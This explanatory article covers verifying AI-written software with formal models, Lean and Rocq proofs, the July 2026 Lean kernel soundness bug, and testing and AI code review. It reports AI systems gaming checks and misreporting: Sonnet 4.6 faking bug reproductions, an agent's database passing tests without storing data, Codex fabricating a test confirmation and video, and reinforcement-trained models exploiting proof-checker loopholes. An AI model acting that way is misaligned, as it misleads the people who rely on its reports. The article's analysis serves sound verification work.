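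Even after these repairs, 48.8% of the reported violations were false alarms when Specula tried to reproduce them in the real programs, and 47.5% were bugs. Specula used the evidence from the false alarms to correct the model or its invariants. Cheng, Su and colleagues acknowledge that a model can still differ from the code in ways they didn't catch, which can hide bugs.

### Why a wrong model can find real bugs

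The 16 proposed fixes to Anthropic's software came from formalising the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, reported in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 had formalised it in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the fixes dealt with bugs and race conditions (errors that depend on the order of events).

These fixes can be correct even if the formal models were inaccurate. A model can show a sequence of events that might cause a failure, and a developer can then look for that sequence in the code or make the program perform it. If the real program fails, the bug exists, even if the model is wrong elsewhere. The 249 bugs Specula found in 48 systems are likewise good evidence, because it reproduced each one in the real code. The systems' developers have so far confirmed 68 of the 89 that the researchers reported. The agents found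 about a fifth of the 249 while reading and modelling the code, before TLC had checked anything.

The work left for people can be small. For GCC's libgomp, a library that helps programs run on several processor cores, Specula ran for about six hours and found two bugs, including a deadlock that had been in the code for at least five years. People needed 1.5 hours to confirm them. But they have to check that a reproduction is genuine. With Sonnet 4.6, Specula made six false bugs look real by putting the running program into states it could not have reached, despite instructions not to. It didn't do this with Opus 4.8.

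A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, an AI-written model can omit the code that handles an error, or assume that one function never calls back into another. A proof about that model would still be valid, but the program could fail in the part missing from the model. TLC may also stop before it has visited every state.

Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which has a commercial reason to stress this gap because it sells audits and verification, but their argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Crichton (2026) likewise notes in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* that TLA+ can check a model of Raft but not whether a Rust program implements Raft correctly.

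### Running the model and the program on the same inputs

If a model can run as a program, the easiest way to look for differences is to give the model and the original program the same generated inputs and compare the results. This is called differential fuzzing. CPython was compared with its formal copies this way, and SysMoBench uses recordings to apply a similar idea to systems whose behaviour also depends on timing.

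If the model and the program agree on many random inputs, they probably differ rarely, but the tests can miss rare cases, as fuzzing for crashes can. If the model is wrong on one input in a million, a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing the error. An attacker who knows about the error needs only one such input. Crichton calls differential testing a workaround and prefers languages in which programmers can prove that the code itself meets the specification.

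### Translating the program by fixed rules

A language model that reads a program and writes Lean produces its own interpretation of the code. A mechanical translator instead applies a fixed rule to each kind of statement, based on a precise definition of what that statement does. Researchers can prove each rule correct and then extend the result to whole programs, because programs are built from these statements. The correctness proof of the CompCert compiler works this way. Even without such a proof, correcting a faulty rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas AI-written models have to be corrected one at a time.

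Aeneas translates programs from Rust into Lean. Take this function, which adds 1 to a number stored elsewhere in the program:

```rust
fn increment(x: &mut u32) { *x += 1; }
```

The mark "&mut" gives the function exclusive access to the number while it runs, so a translator can turn the function into a mathematical one that takes x and returns x + 1, or an error if the result doesn't fit into 32 bits. According to Lean's description of the method, proofs about many Rust programs then don't have to deal with memory.

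Slides from Lean (2026) state that Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify the cryptographic library SymCrypt as its engineers write it, without restricting them to a special subset of Rust. This doesn't work for all code. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how the company rewrote a function from the cryptographic library Plonky3 before it could translate it. The proof then covers the rewritten version, and somebody has to check that it behaves like the original.

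Mechanical translation also makes it practical to repeat checks when the code changes. *Kani* (Zech, 2026) describes a tool that translates the Rust compiler's intermediate code for an automatic checker. In a campaign to verify Rust's standard library, the tool checks more than 16,000 small test programs after every change.

### Google's Anneal

Google's Anneal extends this approach to "unsafe" Rust, code that can bypass some of the compiler's memory checks. The Lean slides attribute about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to such code. Programmers usually explain in a comment why an unsafe operation is safe, but the compiler can't check the comment.

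An earlier guide to the tool, *Anneal*, gives the example of a fast division function that is safe only if the divisor isn't zero and the division leaves no remainder. The Rust compiler accepts a call that divides 1 by 0, although the result is undefined. With Anneal, the programmer writes both conditions in a formal notation next to the function. Anneal then rejects the call because it cannot prove that the divisor isn't zero.

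Google's Anneal translates the compiler's intermediate code into Lean, whose kernel checks the proofs. An AI agent may write the proofs but doesn't write the model of the program. Anneal also lists what it has proved, what it assumes and what it couldn't verify. The *Anneal* website advises users to review the assumptions closely. These include the behaviour of any C or assembly code that the program calls, which the programmer has to describe by hand.

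For now, Anneal covers little of the code it is meant for. According to the Chinese news report *谷歌开源Rust形式化验证工具Anneal，尝试用数学证明代码内存安全* (凤凰网, 2026), the default settings of the version released in December mainly support code without pointers, on one type of processor, but much unsafe Rust exists to work with pointers. An experimental setting supports some pointers but doesn't fully model what happens when several refer to the same memory. Nobody has independently audited the tool. Google considers it useful for finding bugs but does not yet trust it to show that a program is correct.

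### Proving that the program follows the model

A line-by-line translation of a distributed database would contain far too much detail for TLC. Engineers can keep a simple model for such a system if they prove that the program refines it, which means that everything the program does corresponds to something the model allows. They define a function f that turns each detailed state of the program into a state of the model, and then prove two conditions:

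1. If s is a starting state of the program, f(s) is a starting state of the model.
2. If the program can go from a reachable state s to s′, then either f(s) = f(s′) or the model can go from f(s) to f(s′) in one step.

Suppose a server adds an entry to its log by reserving space, writing the data and then increasing a counter, and f depends only on the entries up to the counter. The first two operations leave the model's state unchanged, and the third matches the model's action "add an entry". Applying the conditions to each step in turn shows that f maps every state the program reaches to a state the model can reach. Any invariant proved for the model, once translated through f, therefore holds for the program.

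SysMoBench's conformance test is similar to checking condition 2 for the steps in a recording, while a refinement proof covers every possible step. Even a refinement proof doesn't guarantee that a database ever answers a request, because a program that starts correctly and then does nothing satisfies both conditions. That guarantee needs a separate proof of progress. In SysMoBench, AI-written models from 2025 violated 41.9% of the progress requirements but only 8.3% of the requirements that something bad never happens.

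A refinement proof also needs an exact formal model of the program, so it works best with mechanical translation. In Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code*, for example, the team turns a published standard into a formal specification, uses Aeneas to translate the Rust code into a model, and proves that the model and specification agree. People still have to confirm that the specification matches the standard, but they don't have to trust an AI's reading of the code.

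## The Lean bug of July 2026: whether the proof checker can be trusted

Trusting a formal proof means trusting the program that checked it. Lean checked the proofs about lean-zip and SymCrypt, and Rocq checked Anthropic's no-crash proofs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a proof, written with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof was invalid, but both Lean and a second, independent checker accepted it.

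The conjecture is nearly a century old and concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually leads to 1.

### Why one error in the kernel is enough

Lean is a large program, and AI agents often add code to it. Most of this code doesn't have to be correct, because it must eventually produce a complete proof in a small formal language, and a component called the kernel checks every step. If a bug in the code that searches for proofs produces an invalid one, the kernel rejects it. Users therefore have to trust only the kernel, the compiler that builds it, and the hardware it runs on.

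A bug in the kernel, however, can affect theorems on any subject. Suppose it lets someone prove both a statement A and its opposite, "not A". They can then prove any other statement S, such as the claim that the Collatz conjecture is false. From A it follows that "A or S" is true, and since "not A" rules out A, S must be true. Developers call this kind of bug a soundness bug, and they usually demonstrate one by proving "False", a statement that should have no proof.

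Ordinary programming mistakes can cause such bugs. When a file defines a new type of data, it includes rules for computing with that type, and a checker should work out the rules itself and compare them with the file's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, part of a public test suite for Lean checkers, targets a checker that accidentally compares the file's rules with themselves and so accepts any rules. The test supplies a wrong rule for the natural numbers that allows a proof of False.

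### How two checkers accepted the same false proof

De Moura traces the July bug to types that contain other types, in an account excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. To handle such a nested type, Lean's kernel creates a simplified helper type and checks that. If the inner type had a parameter that its contents never mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could use a meaningless expression as that parameter and then use it to prove False.

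The part of Lean that reads the user's text would normally have caught the meaningless expression. Kumar's proof bypassed that part by using metaprogramming, code that runs inside Lean while it processes a file, to send the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura stresses that the error was in Lean's implementation, not in its underlying logic.

Users who don't want to rely on one kernel can run the proof through another. The main external checker for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It checked the parameter that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression picked one component out of a structured value, nanoda didn't verify the name of the value's type. Kumar's proof had a meaningless expression of this kind in the skipped parameter, so both checkers accepted the proof.

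The proof passed a week-old version of nanoda. The current version would have rejected it, since Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's bug and a fix was already available. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its code for these types is a port of the official code.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier fuzzed lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. In August they made the kernel stricter about related definitions.

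According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an article on the forum LessWrong, Kumar knew about the bug and used it to draw attention to a new company whose product uses Candle, a proof checker that he and others have verified. De Moura says Kumar considers it a coincidence that the nanoda bug came to light at the same time, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggests another explanation, that models able to find such bugs have only recently become available.

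### Other flaws found in 2026

Several other discoveries fit Breitner's explanation. On 22 July, Lean (2026) had released version 4.32.1 to fix a different kernel soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof, so the bug added little danger.

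For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's guidance recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays that data through the kernel and checks that the proved statement matches the trusted one. Comparator stopped attacks based on Hulin's bug. But the bug in Kumar's proof survived the export, and according to the release note from Lean (2026), it could get any theorem past comparator.

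A researcher using Claude also found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz news in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* He pointed out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other systems.

The flaw that Trail of Bits reported in September was outside the kernel, in a mismatch between Lean's two ways of working out a function's result. Lean can use the function's logical definition, or it can run compiled code and trust the answer. For a function that cuts a piece out of a string, the definition gave an empty string when the position was extremely large, while the compiled code gave the whole string. Together, these results yield a false proof that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Trail of Bits used this contradiction to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is a few lines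 long.

Lean's editor showed blue double check marks next to this proof. According to Lean's guidance, these marks are sufficient for everyday use, but they only show that the proof follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. An axiom is a statement that a proof may use without proving it, and a proof that relies on compiled code needs an extra one. Listing the theorem's axioms in Lean reveals this extra axiom, but it may not reveal a kernel bug.

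*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an overflow in Lean's runtime. That bug was also outside the kernel, and it did not provide a way to prove a false theorem.

### Do several checkers multiply the protection?

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one faulty proof in a million. Real checkers tend to share errors, so both will accept the same faulty proof more often than that.

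In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena was testing 36 checkers, written in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven, including the official kernel and nanoda, accepted none of them, although some couldn't process every test. The other nine accepted between one and six each, and six of them accepted the same invalid proof.

The checker nanoclo accepted two invalid proofs, and lazylean accepted three, including the same two. If their errors were unrelated, the expected number of shared errors would be 97 × (2/97) × (3/97), or about 0.06.

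Checkers can share errors because they share code. Lean Kernel Arena's page *Checker "lean4lean"* says that this checker derives from the official one and is "not really an independent implementation". Checkers can also share errors because some parts of proof checking are difficult for everyone. All five invalid proofs that the checker metalean-fast accepted involve nested types, and one of them tests for the July bug.

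These scores also overstate how reliable the checkers are, because their developers can see the tests and fix whatever fails. A perfect score shows that a checker has no known bug of the kinds tested. It doesn't rule out unknown bugs, and the July bug was unknown until someone looked for it.

Multiplying the checkers' failure rates is even less reliable when someone is searching for a loophole, because the risk then depends on whether there is one they can find, not on how often a random faulty proof gets through. If each of two checkers had a 20% chance of containing such a loophole at any given time (an invented figure), both would contain one 4% of the time, which is 40,000 times as often as one in a million.

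This still understates the value of a second checker, because a false proof contains at least one invalid step and passes only if every checker accepts that step. Kumar's proof needed an expression that one checker ignored and the other misread, which is much harder to construct than an exploit for a single checker. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep all their checkers up to date. Slides from Lean also mention that when two kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement exposes a bug that neither would have revealed alone.

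### Honest mistakes and models rewarded for acceptance

A model trying to write a valid proof makes ordinary errors, such as missing a case or using a lemma that doesn't apply, and kernels routinely reject these. A model is very unlikely to have triggered the July bug by accident, because it would have had to write code that bypasses Lean's normal input, build an unusual nested type and put a meaningless expression in the one place the kernel didn't check.

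Reinforcement learning can change what a model tries to do, because the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Proof checkers are attractive for this because they can assign rewards automatically. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training problems are false because of a faulty translation. A model that writes only valid proofs can earn a reward on at most 900 problems, while one that finds a loophole in the checker can earn a reward on all 1,000, including the true problems that are too hard for it. Training will therefore favour the loophole over valid proofs.

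Trainers can watch for this by including statements they know to be false, since an accepted proof of one reveals a loophole. But they would also need to be sure the statements are false as written in Lean, because a small mistake in a definition can make them provable.

Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong article, have bet $256 on whether such cheating will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and nobody discovers the flaw for at least 48 hours. A subtly wrong theorem statement also counts as a flaw. Max argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately searched for all the soundness bugs it reported to Lean's developers or found some because models exploited them during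 training.

Thomas, who reviews Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them, but thinks experts will notice. Exploits tend to be brittle. For example, when someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean text, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Experts can also load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and inspect it without running the attacker's code. Thomas is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof, since models can easily write 100 million lines.

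The Collatz case supports Thomas so far, because everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could see the cheating. But people reviewed it because it appeared to settle a famous problem. A proof that a parser never reads outside its buffer is unsurprising, and most teams would accept it without asking two Lean experts to look. Cheating in proofs about software could therefore go unnoticed for much longer than in mathematics.

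### Buzzard's questions, applied to software

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI. The first is whether the formal statement matches the informal one. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

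A statement this short is easy for an expert to check, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom Math has published an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's Lean statement means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully.

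In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume so.

Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard made no statement about the proof until the code had compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory do anything to the computer, including delete its files.

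The same questions apply to the claim that a routine in the cryptographic library Plonky3 is correct. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) describe a method for proving such claims in which AI systems write proofs about a Lean translation of the Rust code.

For software, Buzzard's first question has two parts. Someone has to compare the Lean theorem with what the routine is supposed to do, and the Lean version of the routine with the Rust code that people run. The question about compiling also covers more than it does in mathematics, because the whole project has to compile for the version of Plonky3 that people use.

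Klaus and colleagues wrote in May that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", because the kernel checks every proof. The Collatz proof showed two months later that this is true only if the kernel has no exploitable bugs. A team that relies on an AI-written proof should also check the list of axioms, run comparator with a theorem statement a person has approved, and recheck the exported proof with a current version of nanoda.

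### How this risk compares with the others

The incidents suggest that errors in the checker are currently a much smaller source of false approvals than wrong specifications or unfaithful models. People found the flaws in Lean and its checkers by searching for them, usually with AI, and none of the accounts describes anyone relying on a false theorem by mistake. Wrong specifications, by contrast, turn up in routine work, as the experiments with contest problems and the errors in CLEVER's reference specifications showed. In OpenAI's release, about one proof in eight was missing its main theorem, and the incidents suggest that far fewer proofs exploit a checker bug.

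Experience among Lean users also supports this. In a Zulip Chat Archive thread, one participant gives a changed theorem statement and extra axioms as examples of what is wrong with a faulty proof. A reader can find both without suspecting the kernel.

Checker bugs are also easier to deal with than wrong specifications. The developers can fix a bug for everybody within hours, and users can then recheck all their old proofs automatically. In Lean Kernel Arena's tests, checking Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda 16 minutes and the fastest checker about one minute. A person has to notice each wrong specification, and fixing one doesn't fix the others.

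This comparison could change if developers train models to get proofs accepted without checking how the models do it. A model that has learned to exploit a checker could use the same loophole for every false claim it needs to prove, so the errors would no longer be rare accidents.

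## Tests, bug-finding assistants and human review where no proof exists

Most software has tests but no proofs, and tests can be easy to exploit, whereas exploiting a flaw in a proof checker takes rare skill. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) used AI to build key-value stores, which are simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. One agent made such a store about six times faster, with a new version that passed every correctness test but no longer stored the values.

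Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, explain the trick. The benchmark that measured the speed computed its values from a seed, a starting number that always leads to the same sequence. The agent's program kept the seed and recomputed each value when the benchmark asked for it. In outline, with invented names:

```
write(key, value):  ignore the value
read(key):          return formula(seed, key)
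```

The written requirements didn't state that a database must keep whatever its users supply, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to state this. The test data were also predictable, unlike real users' data. A test that wrote random values and read them back would have caught the problem at once, because the program could not have recomputed them. Adding the missing requirement alone would not have been enough, since the program would still have passed the old tests. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding both the requirement and the random-value test, and perhaps also a monitor that compares returned values with the ones written. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, would also hide some test cases from the agent while it works.

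A formal specification would have been short:

for every key k and value v: if the latest write to k was v, then read(k) = v.

No valid proof of this exists for the agent's program. In this case, a person could confirm the specification much faster than they could read the database code, but somebody has to think of writing the specification first.

Liu and colleagues' own system, Jitskit, includes an AI auditor that looks for tests the new program fails. Jitskit's databases passed those tests too, and they beat the best existing product in all 18 configurations, by a factor of up to 4.6. Without Jitskit, Claude Code either cheated or produced databases that were slower than Jitskit's by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4.

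### What running the program can settle

Reproducing a single failure confirms that the code has a bug, even if the assistant that found the input is unreliable. The claim that there is no bug covers every input, so no number of passing runs can confirm it.

Passing runs put a likely upper bound on how often a program fails. If it fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a million passing runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about three inputs in a million. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail about 300 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones. The fast database never failed on the benchmark's data, but would have failed on almost anything a real user stored.

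Some bugs depend on timing as well as input. Antithesis' *wal reset bug* describes one in SQLite, a database known for having very few bugs. The bug had been there since 2010, but the developers apparently didn't learn of it until 2026. It occurs only when two operations happen at almost the same moment, and the developers were never able to trigger it in normal operation. To test their fix, they had to add code that forces this timing.

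This kind of confirmation only partly works for the claim "this change fixes the bug". Rerunning the failing input shows whether that failure is gone, but other inputs may still trigger the same fault. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 repair six serious security flaws. Few repairs blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. The models often blocked only some of the ways, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Krentsel and colleagues cite a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, the collection of bugs that Meta used. There, 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed the developers' own tests.

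To replace human confirmation, a reproduction of a bug must also run the real program in an environment that the agent cannot alter. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a case from 2025 in which Dan Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. Codex named several wrong changes and then a plausible one, which it said a test had confirmed. It also made a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the video showed an artificial browser environment built to fake the failure. The next change Codex named was the right one, and Luu still considers the whole exercise a big time saver.

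### Rules tried on many generated inputs

A test also needs a way to tell right results from wrong ones, which testers call an oracle. A crash is enough to show that something went wrong. For other bugs, the best oracle is often a second program that computes the same thing in a simpler way. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a Rust library that searches text for patterns. The pattern `.abb|b` means "any character followed by abb, or a single b". In the text "zabb", the whole text matches, but an older version of the library returned only "b". It didn't crash, so a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would have missed the bug. matklad wrote a fuzzer that found this bug and another in the same version, but calls this weak evidence for the method because the target was known in advance.

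Property-based testing uses a general rule as the oracle. The programmer states the rule and the kind of input it applies to, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks the rule. For the database, a test with the Python tool Hypothesis could look like this:

```python
@given(st.binary(), st.binary())
def test_store(key, value):
    db.write(key, value)
    assert db.read(key) == value
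```

The top line makes Hypothesis generate arbitrary byte strings for the key and the value. The agent's fast database would fail the test almost immediately. However, a database that kept only its latest entry would pass, so a better test would write many entries before reading any back.

Such a rule is a specification, and it can be too weak in the same ways as one written for a proof. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate the method in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* with a sorting test that, like the weak specification discussed earlier, accepts an empty result. Unlike a proof, property-based testing covers only the generated inputs, but it needs no formal model because it runs the real program.

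### An agent that writes its own rules

Maaz and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, Northeastern University and the research programme MATS, built an agent that tests existing Python code. It reads the code, its documentation and the places that call it, proposes properties the code should have, and writes tests for them in Hypothesis. If a test fails, the agent assesses whether the code or the test is wrong, and if it passes, whether the test could have failed at all. In one run, the agent found that it had wrapped an entire test in code that suppresses errors. Without the wrapper, the test failed and revealed a bug.

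The researchers ran the agent with Opus 4.1 on more than 100 popular packages and got 984 bug reports. They reviewed 50 by hand and judged 56% valid, but only 32% both valid and worth reporting. With a sample of 50, the true share of valid reports could plausibly be from 42% to 69%. They then had Opus 4.1 score all the reports out of 15, using criteria based on their manual review. Among the top-scoring reports, 86% were valid and 81% were both valid and worth reporting.

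In a later round with Sonnet 4.5 on ten important packages, three paid experts reviewed the most serious reports, spending an average of one hour per bug. The team dropped any report that even one expert was unsure about, and reviewed the rest themselves before sending anything to a package's maintainers. At an hour per report, a reviewer reading the reports in no particular order would spend about three hours for each bug worth reporting. Reading only the top-scoring reports would reduce that to about 1.2 hours, but would miss the valid bugs further down the list.

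The team initially sent maintainers five reports, each with a proposed repair:

- In NumPy, a function that draws random numbers from a distribution with only positive values sometimes returned negative ones. The maintainers accepted a repair that the researchers had worked out themselves, because the agent's version was wrong.
- A function in an Amazon library that should split a dictionary into chunks kept returning the first chunk. The agent had tested whether the chunks add up to the original.
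- Another Amazon tool computed the same hash, a short number that stands for a piece of data, for every list. The agent had tested whether different inputs get different hashes. No hash function can guarantee this, but the rule still led to a real bug.
- A tool for displaying text produced invalid colour codes because of a missing bracket.
- In python-dateutil, the function that computes the date of Easter returned days that weren't Sundays.

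The Easter report was wrong. The dates were in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers explained that the result was intended. The agent's test did fail reproducibly, but it relied on the rule that Easter falls on a Sunday, which doesn't hold when a program reads a Julian date as a modern one. Running the code confirmed that it broke the rule, but only the maintainers could decide whether the rule was right.

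### Bugs that break unwritten rules

*No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes rules that every program should follow, such as staying within its memory, from rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Fuzzers and Anthropic's no-crash proofs deal mainly with the universal rules. Anthropic calls violations of a program's own rules logic bugs. They usually don't cause a crash, and often nobody has written down the rules they break.

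Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. In one, agentic code review, the model explores the code, identifies a possible bug and tries inputs. In another, an informal correctness proof, the model writes an argument in ordinary language that the code obeys its rules, and a step it can't justify points to a possible bug. In a third, LLM-assisted fuzzing, the model helps a fuzzer generate inputs.

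The remaining method is symbolic execution. An engine runs the program with unknowns instead of actual values, and a solver searches for values that lead to an error. For the read_at function introduced earlier, the solver would search for an index that is both negative and smaller than len, and would return −1.

According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, the benchmark consisted of 21 bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in SQLite, eight in the image library image-png, three in the compression library zstd and one in another compression library, Brotli. The model received the source code from before the repair and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. If any of them gave a different result in the repaired version, the bug counted as found. Each method had three runs per bug. In the blind trials, the model had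 to work out the broken rule for itself, and in the informed trials the researchers supplied it. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| LLM-driven symbolic execution | 0 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |

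The two methods that rely on reading and reasoning did far better than the two that add heavy tooling, partly because a model can infer what code is supposed to do from its names, comments and surroundings. Anthropic attributes the models' ability both to this inference and to their testing of hypotheses. A fuzzer can't infer the rules that code should follow, so the model has to supply them.

Fuzzing found only one bug even when the model knew the rule, probably because most of these bugs need an unusual but valid input, such as a particular combination of database commands, which a fuzzer rarely produces. With symbolic execution, the engine seems to have been the obstacle, since the model had already found 13 bugs by reading. Such engines have to follow many paths through a program, and 30 independent yes-or-no decisions create more than a billion paths.

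The difference between blind and informed trials matters more for formal checking. Once given the rule, the model found nearly every bug just by reasoning about the code. Much of the difficulty was in knowing what the program should do, which is also the hard part of writing a specification.

The score measures how many bugs a method finds, but not its precision. A run could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one and still count as a success. The grader also could not recognise a good input without the repaired version. There is no repaired version for an unknown bug, so a person has to decide which output is right.

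Newer models are much better at this work. In blind code review, Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the models may have read about these bugs in training, but that can't explain the previously undisclosed bugs the researchers found in a separate round. Those were in macOS, the Rust compiler, the security component Caliptra and the Linux eBPF verifier. The verifier decides whether code from an application may run inside the kernel, a task for which Necula and Lee proposed using proofs in 1996. Bugs in a verifier or a compiler are especially serious because other programs rely on them for safety.

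### Real crashes that no user can reach

In July 2026, Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* described a different kind of misleading bug report. The firm asked OpenAI's model to find a dangerous class of bugs in zlib, the C library that lean-zip imitates. Because specialists had already read zlib's code many times, the model built fuzzers for a dozen entry points instead of reading it further. Trail of Bits estimates that this work would have taken a skilled researcher weeks. The most successful fuzzer found bugs that appear only when the operating system can't accept data as fast as zlib writes it.

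Early on, GPT-5.5-Cyber made a function called inflateBack crash. This function passes its results to other functions that the calling program supplies, and it crashed because one of them was missing. The crash was real, but only a calling program set up in an extremely unlikely way would cause it. The model recorded the crash as unreachable and moved on. According to Trail of Bits, weaker models tend to report such crashes as serious bugs.

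Trail of Bits attributes much of the success to a strict definition of a reportable finding. Without one, an agent will confidently report misuse of the library and ordinary error messages as bugs. The definition is a specification because it determines which callers and inputs the library must handle. People can write it once and apply it to every report.

Even a reachable bug may not matter to anyone, but each report still takes up a maintainer's time. Keles (2026) filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, after personally sorting through as many as possible. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles wonders whether these bugs were perhaps not very important if billions of people have never run into them.

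### How often AI review comments are right

Many teams now have an AI comment on changes before a person reads them. *Finding Bugs using LLMs* (Felsing, 2026) describes how the database company Materialize has agents look for bugs in every change that is ready for review. The time this saves depends on the comments' precision, and opinions of the tools vary widely. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, 2026) mentions teams that credit them with catching over 95% of bugs, and developers who dismiss the comments as "text noise".

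The more detailed figures come from companies that sell competing tools. LogicStar had Claude Code search a whole codebase, with 20 rules about the kinds of bugs to expect. The search cost $78 and raised 166 issues, of which 78 (47%) were distinct, real bugs. Precision may have been somewhat higher, since some of the other 88 issues were duplicates. Only four of the bugs were serious. The 47% figure is close to the 56% that Maaz and colleagues measured for unranked reports, although their agent had run a failing test for each one.

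ZeroPath's *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* tested the model on 435 C functions with known security flaws. Depending on the instructions, the model found between 25.1% and 28.5% of the flaws, and in up to about 60% of the functions it also reported something that may not have been a flaw. If it behaved the same way in ordinary code, where perhaps ten functions in 1,000 have a security flaw, it would find about three of the ten and raise doubtful warnings about as many as 600 functions. Newer models are likely to do better, as they did on the logic bugs, but their precision will still be lower in code with few flaws.

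Successes alone therefore don't show whether a tool saves work. Before releasing an earlier Mythos model, Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings in a sample of 198. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this figure leaves out how often the model wrongly flagged safe code. Independent researchers had found that similar models also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that developers had already repaired.

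Having a second AI review the comments helps with ordinary mistakes. Krentsel and colleagues point out that it helps less with errors like the one in the database, because every reviewer works from the same incomplete requirements. A comment that comes with a failing test is easier to trust, since a machine can rerun the test. The person then only has to decide whether the test reflects real use and whether the program should behave differently.

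### What human reviewers catch

LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites an often-quoted 2008 finding by Capers Jones that formal inspections uncovered 60–65% of hidden defects, compared with about 30% for most forms of testing. These figures may not apply to current reviews of AI-written code. In a formal inspection, several people prepare and go through the code together following a planned procedure, while most reviews today consist of a colleague reading a change on a screen. The code Jones studied was also written by people, whose mistakes may be easier for other people to recognise.

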